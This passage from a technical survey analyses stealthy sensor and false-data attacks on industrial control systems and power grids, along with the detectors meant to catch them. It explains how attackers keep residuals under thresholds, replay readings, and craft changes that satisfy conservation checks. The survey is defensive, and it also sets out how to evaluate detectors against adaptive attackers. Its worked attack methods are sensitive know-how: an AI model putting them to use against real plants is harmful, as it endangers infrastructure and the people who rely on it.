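That extra time is useful if the operator uses it to restore the system. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) calculates a conservative bound on how long a plant can stay under undetected attack before it leaves its safe range. The operator then schedules recoveries, such as reloading the control software from a trusted copy, at intervals shorter than that bound. Slow attacks of this kind also work outside simulations. *Memoryless Cumulative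 Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) cites a demonstration by Bhatti and Humphreys in which false GPS signals gradually drove a yacht off its route.

In the accumulating process, the estimator absorbs a constant offset. The residual jumps when the offset starts, shrinks by a fifth at each step, and is down to about a tenth of its initial size after ten steps. After that, the residuals look normal even though the estimate is wrong. In the process that returns to rest, a third of the offset stays in the residual for as long as the attack lasts, because the model keeps predicting a return that the readings don't show. A tank level accumulates, so its alarm should stay on until someone has checked the gauge, even if the residual has gone back to normal.

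### What the attacker has to know

To hold the residual at exactly 2.99, the attacker must know the test's limit and the estimator's prediction at every step. Computing the prediction requires the plant model, the gain, the commands and a synchronised copy of the estimator. Murguia and Ruths assume that the attacker has all of this and controls every sensor.

An attacker who can only add a false signal to the genuine reading cannot remove its natural noise. If this attacker raises the average residual by 0.5, the single-step test has about a 48% chance of raising at least one alarm in 100 steps, compared with 24% on clean data, and the estimate moves by 10 standard deviations. The fully informed attacker can move the estimate by 60 standard deviations without raising an alarm.

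Murguia and Ruths also see a security advantage in CUSUM because the attacker has to know the current value of the running sum, which the plant never transmits. This advantage is limited, since the attacker needs that value only for the large opening jump. An attacker who skips the jump and keeps every score at or below the allowance can't raise the sum, whatever its value was before.

A lack of alarms can itself be a sign of an attack. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017), by the same two researchers, points out that a real detector always produces some false alarms, so an attacker who prevents every alarm also stops those. It takes many steps for the missing alarms to become suspicious, though. At a limit of 3, clean data goes 100 steps without an alarm about 76% of the time, and that probability falls to 1% only at about 1,700 steps.

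They therefore also study attackers who keep the alarm rate unchanged. The chi-squared test does not limit how far a residual can exceed α, so an attacker could send a residual of 300 in place of one expected false alarm and move the estimate by 60 in a single step. An estimator that does not use flagged readings to correct itself prevents this.

### Replayed readings and a secret test signal

Every calculation so far assumes that the attacker leaves a trace in the residuals and keeps it small, but several attacks leave no trace that the tests can use.

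The simplest attack replays readings recorded while the plant ran steadily. The estimator corrects its predictions towards whatever readings arrive, so they converge on the predictions it made during the recording. In the process that returns to rest, each step leaves 72% of the difference between the two sets of predictions (0.9 for the return to rest, times 0.8 for the correction). After ten steps less than 4% is left, and the residuals are almost the same as they were during the recording. Meanwhile the attacker can do anything to the real plant without affecting the residuals.

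In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence against attackers who replay recorded sensor readings. The operator adds a small random signal, known only to the control system, to the commands. Griffioen and colleagues call this signal a physical watermark. A recording can be detected because it contains the plant's response to old random commands rather than the latest ones.

The test signal also disturbs the plant. Griffioen and colleagues don't say by how much, but the disturbance can be estimated for the example process, assuming that 0.2 is the best gain and that the detector tests for the specific expected response. A test signal with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes the plant's state vary about 25% more, and takes about 110 steps to give an even chance of exposing a replay at a limit of 3. A standard deviation of 0.5 shortens this to about 17 steps but more than doubles the variation.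 A plant that runs close to its limits may not be able to tolerate either signal.

### Residuals with a normal distribution

An attacker can also reverse the sign of each residual. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018) describe this earlier attack in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*. A Gaussian distribution centred on zero is symmetric, so the reversed residuals have exactly the same distribution as clean ones, and the chi-squared test flags them at its ordinary false-alarm rate. However, the estimator corrects itself in the wrong direction every time. Among attacks that transform the residual linearly and preserve its distribution, this one does the most harm.

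False corrections that go up as often as down do much less harm than a steady push. In the accumulating process, the typical error after 100 steps is about 4 standard deviations instead of 20 or 60. In the process that returns to rest, it is about 0.9.

A cruder version of the attack is more dangerous. The attacker makes every residual positive without changing its size. Squaring removes the sign, so the scores z stay the same and neither the chi-squared test nor a CUSUM on z can detect the attack. The average residual becomes 0.8, which moves the accumulating estimate by 16 standard deviations in 100 steps. This is nearly as far as an attacker can move it under CUSUM by holding the residual constant.

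The signs of the residuals quickly reveal this attack, since ten positive residuals in a row happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. A designer can count signs, or run two CUSUMs on the residual itself, one for upward and one for downward shifts. With an allowance of 0.5 on the signed residual, an attacker who avoids triggering an alarm can move the accumulating estimate by 10 in 100 steps. The two CUSUMs add two tests for each sensor, with their own false alarms.

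CUSIGN, a sign test that Bonczek and Bezzo propose, checks whether each score z lies above or below its normal median. One counter goes up by 1 when the score is above the median and down by 1 when it is below, and a second counter does the opposite. Neither drops below zero. Each raises a flag and restarts when it reaches a small threshold. At a threshold of 2, each counter should raise a flag on one step in six on average when the data are clean. CUSIGN reports an attack if a running average of the flag rate leaves the band from about 0.10 to 0.23.

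Bonczek and Bezzo simulated a small ground vehicle driving round a 5 m square and replaced the noise in its speed sensor with a small fixed value, or with a value that alternated in sign. CUSIGN's flag rate left its band in both cases, while the CUSUM showed no change. They had set the CUSUM to raise alarms on 15% of clean steps, so an operator would probably not have watched it closely.

CUSIGN does well against the attacker who holds the residual at 1. Every score is above the median, so the flag rate climbs towards one step in two and leaves the band after about 23 steps, when the accumulating estimate has moved by 4.6 instead of 20. CUSIGN does not detect the attacker who makes every residual positive, because it works on z and the scores are genuine. By design, it also counts a score just above the median the same as one a hundred times larger, which is why Bonczek and Bezzo pair it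 with CUSUM.

Chattopadhyay and Mitra instead split the sensors into two groups, estimate the state separately from each, and raise an alarm if the estimates disagree. Reversed residuals from a few hacked sensors make one estimate differ from the other. In simulation, this detected up to 75% more attacks, at a low false-alarm rate, than an earlier method that needed some sensors known to be safe. But each sensor has to provide enough information to estimate the state by itself, and the detector has to try every group that the attacker might control. With ten sensors and up to three of them hacked, that is 120 comparisons. If the attacker controls all the sensors, both estimates go wrong together.

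### Motions the sensors do not show

The state of some plants can change without affecting their readings. Suppose a scale weighs two connected tanks together. Someone who takes over the pump between them can empty one into the other, and the total weight stays the same. No test on the residuals can detect this, however sensitive, because the readings are genuine and match the prediction. Engineers call such hidden motions the plant's zero dynamics. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo characterised undetectable attacks in these terms in 2013, for plants without noise. The defence is to add another sensor, in this case a level gauge on one of the tanks.

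An attacker who controls both the commands and the sensors can create a hidden motion in any linear plant. In the method Griffioen and colleagues describe, the attacker sends extra commands, uses a model to calculate their effect on the readings, and subtracts that effect from the readings. The residuals are then the same as they would be without the attack.

A secret test signal does not help detect an attacker who sends extra commands and removes their effect from the readings, because the plant still responds to the signal and the attacker leaves that response in place. The attacker's model of the plant does not have to be very good either. If an attacker pushes the accumulating process by 0.6 a step and gets the plant's response wrong by 5%, the uncancelled part shifts the average residual by only 0.15 standard deviations.

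Griffioen and colleagues describe a moving target defence, which keeps the attacker from learning the model. The operator changes some property of the plant, or of an extra system attached to it, on a secret schedule. This requires equipment whose behaviour the operator can vary without causing problems. Like the test signal, the defence fails if the attacker can obtain the random numbers it uses.

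Plants that are unstable on their own, such as a rocket or a pendulum balanced upright, allow an attack through the sensors alone. Murguia and Ruths note that with such a plant, an attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while raising no alarms. Suppose that any deviation grows by 5% a step, the gain is still 0.2, and the attacker adds to the readings a false signal that starts at 0.5 and grows at the same rate. The estimator follows this signal because it looks like the plant's own motion. The shift in the residual starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 16% a step, while the false signal reaches about 66 after 100 steps. This attacker needs to know the growth rate, but not the true readings, the estimate or the detector's limit.

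### Comparisons in simulation

In support of detectors that use past readings, Murguia and Ruths cite *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), an evaluation by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues. Murguia and Ruths also simulated attacks on their own reactor, with a single-step test and CUSUM both set to a 2% false-alarm rate. With an allowance of 6, the single-step test permitted a final error 1.28 times as large as CUSUM did. The gap was small because the allowance was large, and an allowance close to 3 would have raised the ratio to about 1.8.

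Tunga and colleagues compared two attacks that both stayed at the detector's limit. One divided the change in readings among three sensors in the most damaging proportions, and the other changed all three equally. The first did 163% more damage. A residual limit that treats all sensors alike thus leaves the plant most exposed through the sensors to which the controller is most sensitive.

*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (Albustami, Taha and Bou-Harb, 2025) moves from linear plants to a standard simulated power grid with 39 junctions. The model combines equations for the generators' motion with equations for the power flow at each instant. The attacker knows the whole system, and in one version of the attack also keeps the false estimates consistent with the power-flow equations. The table gives the typical error in the estimated state of the grid while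 the attacker stays within each detector's limit.

| | Single-step test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Attacker evades the detector only | 1.56 | about 1.3 |
| Attacker also satisfies the power-flow equations | about 1.3 | about 0.4 |

CUSUM does better against both attacks, and the extra equations appear to leave the attacker able to cause almost no error. The choice of tolerance weakens that conclusion. Albustami and colleagues allow the equations to be out of balance by up to 0.22, which is also the average imbalance they measured without any attack. A check at that tolerance would flag a large share of clean steps, perhaps half, and they report no false-alarm rate for it. At a tolerance of 0.6, the error the attacker could cause rose sharply.

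The CUSUM allowance is also 50.14 for 58 measurements, below the minimum that Murguia and Ruths derived. If the residuals had the spread that the theory assumes, the sum would reach its limit of 116 about once every 15 attack-free steps instead of the intended once every 1,000. Albustami and colleagues tuned the allowance on past residuals, so the actual spread may have been smaller, but the comparison with the single-step test is still less fair than it appears.

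They also compared one CUSUM for all the measurements with a separate one for each. When the attacker controlled 50 measurements, the error reached about 2 with the combined CUSUM and 0.5 with separate ones, which fits the earlier finding that a pooled score dilutes the evidence from each sensor. But with separate CUSUMs, the error fell as the attacker gained more sensors. An attacker who controls 50 sensors can alter only one of them, so controlling more sensors never reduces the damage a competent attacker can do. Their attack algorithm shrinks all the false values by the same factor until every check passes, and a better one would probably do more damage.

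*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) compares a different detector, AD-CPS, with a CUSUM that is combined with a secret test signal and designed to give the earliest possible alarm. AD-CPS subtracts the current residual from the average of the last 20 and flags the step if the difference is large. Its limit can be set without knowing the exact distribution of the noise. On a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, AD-CPS had a much higher detection rate, which is the share of attacked steps that a detector flags.

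| Run | AD-CPS: false alarms | AD-CPS: detection | CUSUM: false alarms | CUSUM: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 85% | 2.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 86% | 2.6% | 48% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 82% | 2.8% | 39% |

AD-CPS flagged more attacked steps with fewer false alarms, but counting flagged steps favours it. A standard CUSUM resets to zero after every alarm and has to build up again, so it can't flag every step of an attack. An operator needs the first alarm, and the table doesn't include the time to reach it. The attack was also conspicuous, with random false values that had ten times the variance of the sensor noise.

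Das and colleagues leave attackers who stay under the threshold to later work, but the design of AD-CPS suggests that it would do badly against them. If an attacker holds the residual constant, the average of the last 20 residuals equals it after 20 steps, and the difference between the two is zero. AD-CPS would then let any constant residual through, whereas the single-step test would catch one above 3 and CUSUM would catch one above about 1.

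## Checking readings against conservation laws

A state estimator corrects itself towards every reading it receives, so a patient attacker can steer its predictions. Some physical relations between readings, called invariants, must hold regardless of what the earlier readings were. For example, water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level. An invariant check calculates how far the readings are from satisfying such a relation and flags them if the gap exceeds a tolerance.

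### A tank with two flow meters

A straight-sided tank has a cross-section of 1.5 m². Its inlet meter reads 2.0 m³/h and its outlet meter reads 2.5 m³/h, so it is losing 0.5 m³ an hour. Its level must therefore fall by 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 m an hour, or 5.6 mm a minute. Now suppose an attacker freezes the reported level.

If the gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 5 mm, the change between two readings has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 mm, because both readings contain noise. After one minute the reported level is 5.6 mm too high, which is 0.8 standard deviations and could easily be noise. After ten minutes it is 56 mm too high, or nearly eight standard deviations. The frozen value would pass a z-score limit the whole time.

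Longer windows help less than this suggests, because flow meters have errors too. If each meter can be wrong by 1% and both errors shift the calculated level in the same direction, it is off by another 30 mm every hour. The table adds this to an allowance of three standard deviations for the gauge (21 mm). The last column gives the fastest steady drift that an attacker can add to the reported level without being flagged.

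| Window | Tolerance | Fastest hidden drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 26 mm | 157 mm an hour |
| 1 hour | 51 mm | 51 mm an hour |
| 24 hours | 741 mm | 31 mm an hour |

Gauge noise is the main source of error in the short window, and meter error is the main source in the long one. A designer can run several windows at once, so that the short one catches sudden changes and the long one slow drift. Even the one-hour window is much stricter than the CUSUM in the earlier tank example, which let an attacker move the false level by 1,440 mm an hour even though its gauge was less noisy. The balance is stricter because it compares the level with the water that went through the meters.

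The attacker can defeat the balance check by also reporting an outflow of 2.0 m³/h. The reported inflow and outflow are then equal, which is consistent with the frozen level reading, so the check passes while the real water level falls by a third of a metre an hour.

If the outlet feeds a second tank with its own gauge and outlet meter, the false outflow contradicts that tank's readings, because the tank receives 0.5 m³/h more than the reported flow. The attacker then has to falsify the second level too, making three false readings instead of two. If the operator has protected that gauge, the attacker can instead falsify the second tank's outlet meter and push the discrepancy further downstream, until it reaches a flow that nobody measures.

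### Writing the rules or mining them

To write an invariant from a plant diagram, an engineer draws a boundary around a tank, lists every pipe that crosses it, and checks that each pipe has a meter. The balance then follows from the tank's dimensions. Pumps and valves give simpler rules. For example, a running pump passes roughly its nominal flow, and a stopped pump passes none. *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016) describes an early experiment in which Adepu and Mathur derived one such rule from a single stage of a water plant and coded it into the stage's controller. They then used three types of stealthy attack to try to overflow a tank and reduce the plant's output.

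Energy balances work the same way. In the heat exchanger, the heat that the fluid absorbs equals its mass flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise. If the plant knows the total heat supplied, it can calculate the expected temperature rise and compare it with the thermometer readings. If an attacker reports an inlet speed of 4.77 m/s instead of 4.0 m/s, the calculated rise is 16% smaller than the real one. For a real rise of 10 °C, the outlet thermometer would read 1.6 °C higher than expected. An attacker who also controls the inlet thermometer can close this gap by reporting the inlet as 1.6 °C warmer.

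Writing rules by hand takes an expert's time at every plant, and *InvarLLM* (2024) gives this as the main obstacle to using such rules widely. The alternative is to mine rules from clean records. Feng et al. (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants*, turn each moment of the log into a list of true statements, such as "pump = on", and search for statements that always occur together. Zhu, Ding and colleagues, in *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems*, also mine rules about how readings change over time.

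Nijsse and colleagues mine rules that look more like those an engineer would write. For each pump or valve, their program checks whether its on and off states split a flow meter's readings into separate, tight groups. For each tank, it fits the change in level over five seconds to the readings of all the plant's flow meters, with a penalty that drives unhelpful coefficients towards zero. It keeps the equation if the flows explain at least 60% of the variation. An engineer can check the coefficients against the drawings, because each should equal the time step divided by the tank's area. For the 1.5 m² tank, that is 0.93 mm of level for each m³/h of flow.

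Mined rules describe what the plant did during the recording, which may be narrower than what physics allows. On one SWaT tank, the outflow was nearly constant in the clean data, so the inflow alone was enough to predict the level. A rule fitted to that data can't check the outflow meter, and a legitimate change in outflow would violate it. Another mined rule linked a flow to pump P-101. When attackers switched P-101 off and the standby pump P-102 took over, the rule flagged the flow because P-101 was off. The flag was useful, but no physical law was violated, and the rule would presumably also flag a routine switch to the standby.

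### Setting the tolerance

Clean readings never satisfy an invariant exactly, so Nijsse and colleagues set a limit on the gap they allow for each invariant. They measure the gaps on clean data that they did not use for fitting, take the 99.9th percentile of their absolute size, and multiply it by 1.5. If the gaps were Gaussian, this limit would be about 4.9 standard deviations, and fewer than one clean row in a million would exceed it.

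On later clean data from SWaT, 0.21% of rows broke at least one of five rules, and 0.36% broke at least one of nine. That is about 36 and 62 rows a day at one row every five seconds. Heavy tails explain part of the excess, and the short calibration period, only about 20 hours of operation, may also contribute. Roughly 14 rows lay above the 99.9th percentile, so a few unusual moments on one day determined each tolerance. If a plant runs differently at weekends, its calibration data needs to include a weekend.

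Nijsse and colleagues suspend each pump rule while the pump is switching on or off. An attacker who controls the reported pump state could keep a rule suspended by reporting constant switching, so a designer should limit how often a rule may be suspended, as Nijsse and colleagues do in one version of their system.

### Changes that satisfy every rule

The tank attack works because the two false readings cancel in the balance. To describe every such attack, write all the readings as a list x and each linear rule as a row of coefficients in a matrix K, so that clean readings satisfy Kx = 0 apart from noise. If the attacker adds a list of changes a, the check calculates

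K(x + a) = Kx + Ka

Changing the readings by a leaves the result of the check unchanged whenever Ka = 0. These changes form the null space of K, and no test on these rules can detect them, however tight its tolerance. The number of independent changes in the null space equals the number of readings minus the number of independent rules. The tank has three readings (inflow, outflow and the rate at which the level changes) and one rule, so there are two independent undetectable changes. The attacker must also be able to alter the readings involved. Someone who controls only the level gauge cannot make an undetectable change, while someone who also controls the outlet meter has one independent way to do so.

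Some members of the null space are easy to find. If Kx = 0, then K(1.3x) = 0 too, so an attacker who controls all the meters in a set of balances can inflate their readings by the same factor and still pass. Replays also pass if they include every reading that the rules use. Nijsse and colleagues cut clean recordings into twelve pieces and shuffled the order, and the result broke the rules on only 0.12% to 0.36% of rows, about as often as genuine data.

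A null space can also contain absurd readings. In one test, an attacker who knew the rules adjusted sensor readings until they satisfied nearly all of the rules, and one flow meter ended up at −62 m³/h. A simple range limit would have caught this, since SWaT's total output is about 1.1 m³/h and the negative sign meant the water was flowing backwards.

### The power-grid form

Liu, Ning and Reiter described the same problem for electricity grids in 2009, and much of the later work uses their notation. A control room estimates the state of the grid, x, from meter readings z = Hx + e, where H describes how each reading depends on the state and e is noise. The estimator finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and tests the residual, z − Hx̂.

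Suppose that the attacker picks any false change of state c and adds a = Hc to the readings. They become

z + a = H(x + c) + e

The readings z + Hc are those the grid would produce in state x + c, so the state estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before the attack.

For example, a junction has a meter on each of three lines. Line A brings in 100 MW, and lines B and C carry away 60 and 40 MW. The state is the pair of outgoing flows, and the reading on A should equal their sum. To add a false 10 MW to line B, the attacker sets c = (10, 0), which gives a = (10, 10, 0). The meters then report 110, 70 and 40 MW, which still balance. If the attacker altered only the meter on B, the readings would be out of balance by 10 MW. With noise of 1 MW on each meter, the imbalance normally has a standard deviation of √3, or 1.7 MW, so a 10 MW imbalance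 would be nearly six standard deviations from zero.

In a real grid, the state usually consists of voltages and phase angles. Changing the angle at one junction changes the flow on every line that meets there, so an attacker usually has to falsify more than two meter readings to hide the change.

### Adding, protecting and placing sensors

The table gives the fewest meters an attacker must falsify to change the reported flow on each line of the junction without breaking the balance.

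| Meters installed | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary meter on each line | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A second ordinary meter on B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The meter on B protected | 2 | impossible | 2 |
| The meters on B and C protected | impossible | impossible | impossible |

A second meter on B makes B harder to falsify, but an attacker can still change A and C together. An extra sensor therefore belongs on the quantity that the downstream model depends on most, or on a pipe or line whose reading the attacker would have to falsify to hide a change in that quantity. It should also report through a different gateway.

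Protecting B and C leaves no attack in the null space, because those two readings determine the whole state. The same holds for any grid where the protected meters are enough to calculate the state, since every false state c would require changing at least one of them. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, which is feasible at a junction but expensive across a country.

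### How many recorded attacks break a rule

On recorded attacks, detection depends more on the limits of metering than on the attacker's skill. Nijsse and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Geumhwan Cho in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 SWaT attacks. They attribute the misses to attacked stages that lacked the necessary meters and to changes that stayed within normal noise. An attacker who knew the invariants would presumably evade detection more often.

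Nijsse and colleagues' own results are similar. They count an attack as covered if more than 1% of its rows break at least one rule. In the last column, each covered attack contributes all its rows, including those that break no rule.

| Testbed and rules | Pump and valve rules | Tank balances | Attacks covered | Share of attacked rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, narrow set | 3 | 2 | 12 of 35 | 10% |
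| SWaT, wide set | 6 | 3 | 20 of 35 | 82% |
| WADI | 7 | 0 | 3 of 14 | 20% |

The balances caught the attack that lowered the LIT-301 level reading by 1 mm a second, because the metered flows were filling the tank while the reported level fell.

The jump from 10% to 82% of rows comes almost entirely from the ten-hour attack, which drained water between stages. The attack broke none of the narrow set's rules, but on 89% of rows it broke a balance in the wide set that spans several stages. Excluding that attack, the wide set covers roughly half of the rows and the narrow set about 30%.

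The wide set's results also somewhat overstate its performance. Nijsse and colleagues introduced its looser mining settings after the narrow set had missed the ten-hour attack, so the recording is no longer an independent test of those settings. The 1% criterion is also lenient, because a single flagged row is enough to count an attack shorter than about eight minutes as covered. If clean rows broke the nine rules at random at the measured rate of 0.36%, an attack-free stretch of 80 rows would count as covered 25% of the time. Real violations probably come in bursts, which would lower that figure, but a few of the 20 may still be due to chance.

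WADI has no usable tank balance because nobody meters the water that its simulated consumers take. The miner found even less on HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, with no pump rules and only three weak balances. An operator can check for this shortage before any attack by mining the plant's clean records and counting the relations that fit well.

Nijsse and colleagues built these rules to screen training data. Several plants train one detector together without sharing their records, and each plant must show that no more than 1% of the rows in its data break a rule. In their main test on SWaT, three of ten plants were malicious and mixed recorded attacks into their data so that the shared detector would learn to treat those attacks as normal. The wide set let through 3 of 60 batches containing attacks, and 38 after the attackers adjusted their sensor readings to fit the rules,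 leaving pump and valve states unchanged. The narrow set let through 24 before the adjustment and 51 after it.

Data that the attackers distorted to fit the rules did about half as much damage to the detector as data that didn't have to fit them. Readings that satisfy an invariant can therefore still be false, but checking the invariant can force an attacker to use a weaker attack.

### Measuring how much conservation restricts an attacker

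Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues quantify that restriction for Melbourne's pedestrian counters. People who walk into a street junction must walk out again, except for those who enter or leave a building, station or car park. Their model estimates the flow on 9,842 street segments, counting each direction separately, from 58 counters that cover 1.18% of them. Its anomaly score combines the difference between predicted and received counts with the imbalance at the junctions.

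They then gave an attacker complete knowledge of the model and its threshold, and searched for the false counts that would distort the estimated flows most without raising an alarm. They ran this search against two versions of the detector, one with the conservation term and one without, both set to the same false-alarm rate. The attack margin is the share of the damage that the conservation term removes.

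| Counters the attacker controls | Flow misattributed, no conservation term | Flow misattributed, with the term | Attack margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 58 | 9.4% | 4.3% | 0.54 |
| 20 of 58 | 62.8% | about 51% | 0.19 |

An attacker who controls one counter cannot report a false crowd that is consistent with the counts at the surrounding junctions, so checking for conservation removes more than half of the damage. If the attacker controls a third of the counters, they can fake a crowd that moves consistently through the network, and the margin falls below 0.2.

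The size of the null space does not predict this decline. Conservation removes at most 4,012 independent changes, about 41% of those otherwise available to the attacker, and that share is almost the same for one counter as for 20. The protection depends on how much damage the remaining changes can do, so a designer who only counts rules and readings will estimate it poorly.

The margin depends on having the right physical relations. When Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues replaced the street map with a network that linked nearby places regardless of whether people could walk between them, the margin for an attacker with five counters fell from 0.39 to 0.09. Detection of simple attacks, such as replays, hardly changed, so testing only on those would not have revealed the loss. The model also needs a limit on how many people can appear or disappear at each junction. Without one, people entering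 or leaving buildings could account for any imbalance, much as WADI's unmetered consumers can account for any missing water.

These margins are estimates, because the search may miss the worst attack. A better search would increase the damage in both columns of the table. The increase would probably be larger for the detector with the conservation term, where the worst attack is harder to find, and the margins would then shrink.

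Counter placement also matters in Melbourne. In a separate test, the researchers withheld ten counters and estimated their counts from the other 48. The model's error was 23% lower than a standard interpolation method's, but this advantage disappeared more than four street segments away. A counter therefore helps to check only nearby streets, so a city that wants to protect a particular street should put counters close to it. The researchers suggest choosing locations to maximise the attack margin but leave this to later work.

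### The thirty-day ramp

In one test of slow attacks, an attacker who controlled five counters added a false amount that grew steadily over 30 days. Detectors raised an alarm within the first week in 47% to 74% of cases, and the researchers' own detector with the conservation term did best. The researchers nonetheless describe the ramp as effectively invisible to every method.

False alarms may reconcile the two. The researchers counted the first alarm after the attack began as a detection, whatever caused it. They set every detector to flag about 1.1% of clean hours, which is nearly two false alarms a week. If these came at random, a detector that did not respond to the attack would still raise at least one alarm in 84% of weeks, and the median wait for the first would be 63 hours. The best detector on the ramp took 79 hours. False alarms that come in clusters leave longer gaps, which could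 explain why the measured figures are worse than chance. The ramp results are therefore no evidence that any detector responded to the attack.

The conservation term made a clearer difference against attacks in which the false counts on five counters agreed with one another. With it, the median time to an alarm fell from 95 hours to 31, about half the time expected from random false alarms.

A conservation check also can't show whether an attacker has reduced every count or fewer people went out that day, because the counts balance at every junction in both cases. When Melbourne's counts collapsed at the start of the pandemic, the detector flagged 42% of the hours in the first month, although there was no attack.

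### Attackers can learn the relations too

An attacker with a recording of normal operation can mine rules similar to the designer's, even if the designer keeps those secret. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) did this for SWaT and WADI in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, by looking for a combination of readings that stays close to zero throughout the clean data. On SWaT, the combination they found averaged 0.01 for normal rows and 0.17 for anomalous ones, so it would also work fairly well for a defender.

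They used it to guide an attack on a neural network that classifies each row as normal or anomalous. To succeed, the attack must find a small change to the readings that both flips the network's classification and keeps the combination within its normal range.

| Attack | SWaT | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| One change for all rows, ignoring the relation | 0% | 0% |
| One change for all rows, respecting the relation | 49.6% | 12.2% |
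| A separate change for each row, ignoring the relation | 32.8% | 1.0% |
| A separate change for each row, respecting the relation | 91.2% | 25.6% |

An attacker can thus use the same relation that might have exposed the attack to search only among changes that pass the check. The experiment's check was weak, though, because it appears to add all the learned relations into one and sets only an upper limit on the total. Testing each relation separately, with both upper and lower limits, would leave the attacker far fewer changes to choose from.

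The attack also started only from normal rows and made the network call them anomalous, which causes false alarms. Hiding a real disturbance by making abnormal readings look normal may be harder, because the disturbance may already break some of the relations.

Physical constraints can also guide a defender's tests. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026) describes a plan to test eight detectors on 134 days of plant data with false readings that respect ten constraints. The constraints include an energy balance, limits on how fast each sensor can change, and a maximum difference of 5 °C across a group of thermometers. Each test also has a version without the constraints, to show whether a detector catches the attack itself or only the impossible readings that a careless attacker would produce. The experiments were still under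 way in April 2026.

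## Testing the check against an attacker who knows it

Someone who knows a check's threshold can work around it, so a detection rate on recorded attacks is a poor guide to how much harm the check prevents. Measuring that harm takes four steps:

1. Set the threshold on clean data so that the detector raises no more false alarms than the operators can handle. Then measure the false-alarm rate on clean data that played no part in setting it.
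2. Run a fixed attack and record the detection rate. Run the same attack without the detector, to make sure that it does harm.
3. Give an attacker the detector, the threshold and the downstream model, and let them search for the readings that do the most harm while the score stays under the threshold.
4. Report the largest undetected harm beside the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, in units that matter to the plant, such as millimetres of water.

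Suppose the check is a limit on one sensor's z-score, and the fixed attack adds five standard deviations. Tightening the limit from 3 to 2 raises the detection rate only from 97.7% to 99.9%. It also lowers the largest z-score an adaptive attacker can hide to 2, but raises the share of clean readings flagged from 0.27% to 4.6%. The operator has to weigh those last two effects against each other, and the detection rate hardly reflects either.

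In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* to plot the largest deviation per minute that an undetected attacker can cause against the average time between false alarms. Their attacker designs a new attack for every threshold and always stays below it, so the detection rate is zero for every detector and cannot be used to rank them.

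The researchers first tried ordinary attacks on the acid dosing of a six-stage water-treatment testbed. A detector with a simple linear model and a running sum caught all of them, including a false pH reading and a hijacked pump. They then searched for attacks that would raise no alarm. Such attacks could push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the filter membranes. This took under three minutes against a linear model and more than five against the best nonlinear one. These results make the detectors look better than they are, because the thresholds in this experiment gave a false alarm at least every few minutes.

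The results on a water tank were better. The tank overflows 0.3 m above its high mark, and the attacks averaged 40 minutes. A running-sum test set to one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented all spills, whereas a single-step test did so only with many false alarms. But the run without attacks lasted eight hours, so the 170-minute figure is based on only about three false alarms.

Urbina and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms on records from a working plant, because simulated false alarms are less realistic, and testing attacks in simulation, because attacking the plant is unsafe. The tester also has to decide what counts as undetected. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) separates attacks that raise no alarms from attacks that keep the alarm rate normal, and both are worth testing.

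### The same lesson in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition arrived at the same procedure at about the same time. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors meant to spot images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They considered attackers who do not know a detector exists, attackers who know its type but not its parameters, and attackers who know everything.

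Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attacks designed for them, and all ten failed. One detector caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attack also had to fool the detector, it succeeded on every image with only slightly larger alterations. They also found that the obvious way of setting up the search for these alterations often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail because the attack itself is weak.

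According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an adaptive test must come after the defence is fully specified, so an old test no longer counts once the detector changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences, even though the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that such tests cannot be automated.

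A search therefore gives only a lower limit on the harm an attacker can do undetected. Unless the design of the check allows someone to calculate the maximum, it may be higher than the search found.

### Remaining life of jet engines

*ConfGuard* compares one check that allows such a calculation with three defences that do not. It uses C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines that run until they fail. The main part of the experiment uses a subset with 100 training engines and 100 test engines, all at sea level with a deteriorating high-pressure compressor (NASA, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*). Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, had already shown that altered readings from this dataset mislead networks that predict remaining life, and that alterations designed for one network often work on others.

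The downstream model in *ConfGuard* reads sensor data from an engine's most recent 30 cycles and predicts how many cycles the engine has left, up to a cap of 125. An engine with more than 60 cycles left counts as healthy. The main harm in the test is a false order, which is a call for immediate maintenance on a healthy engine.

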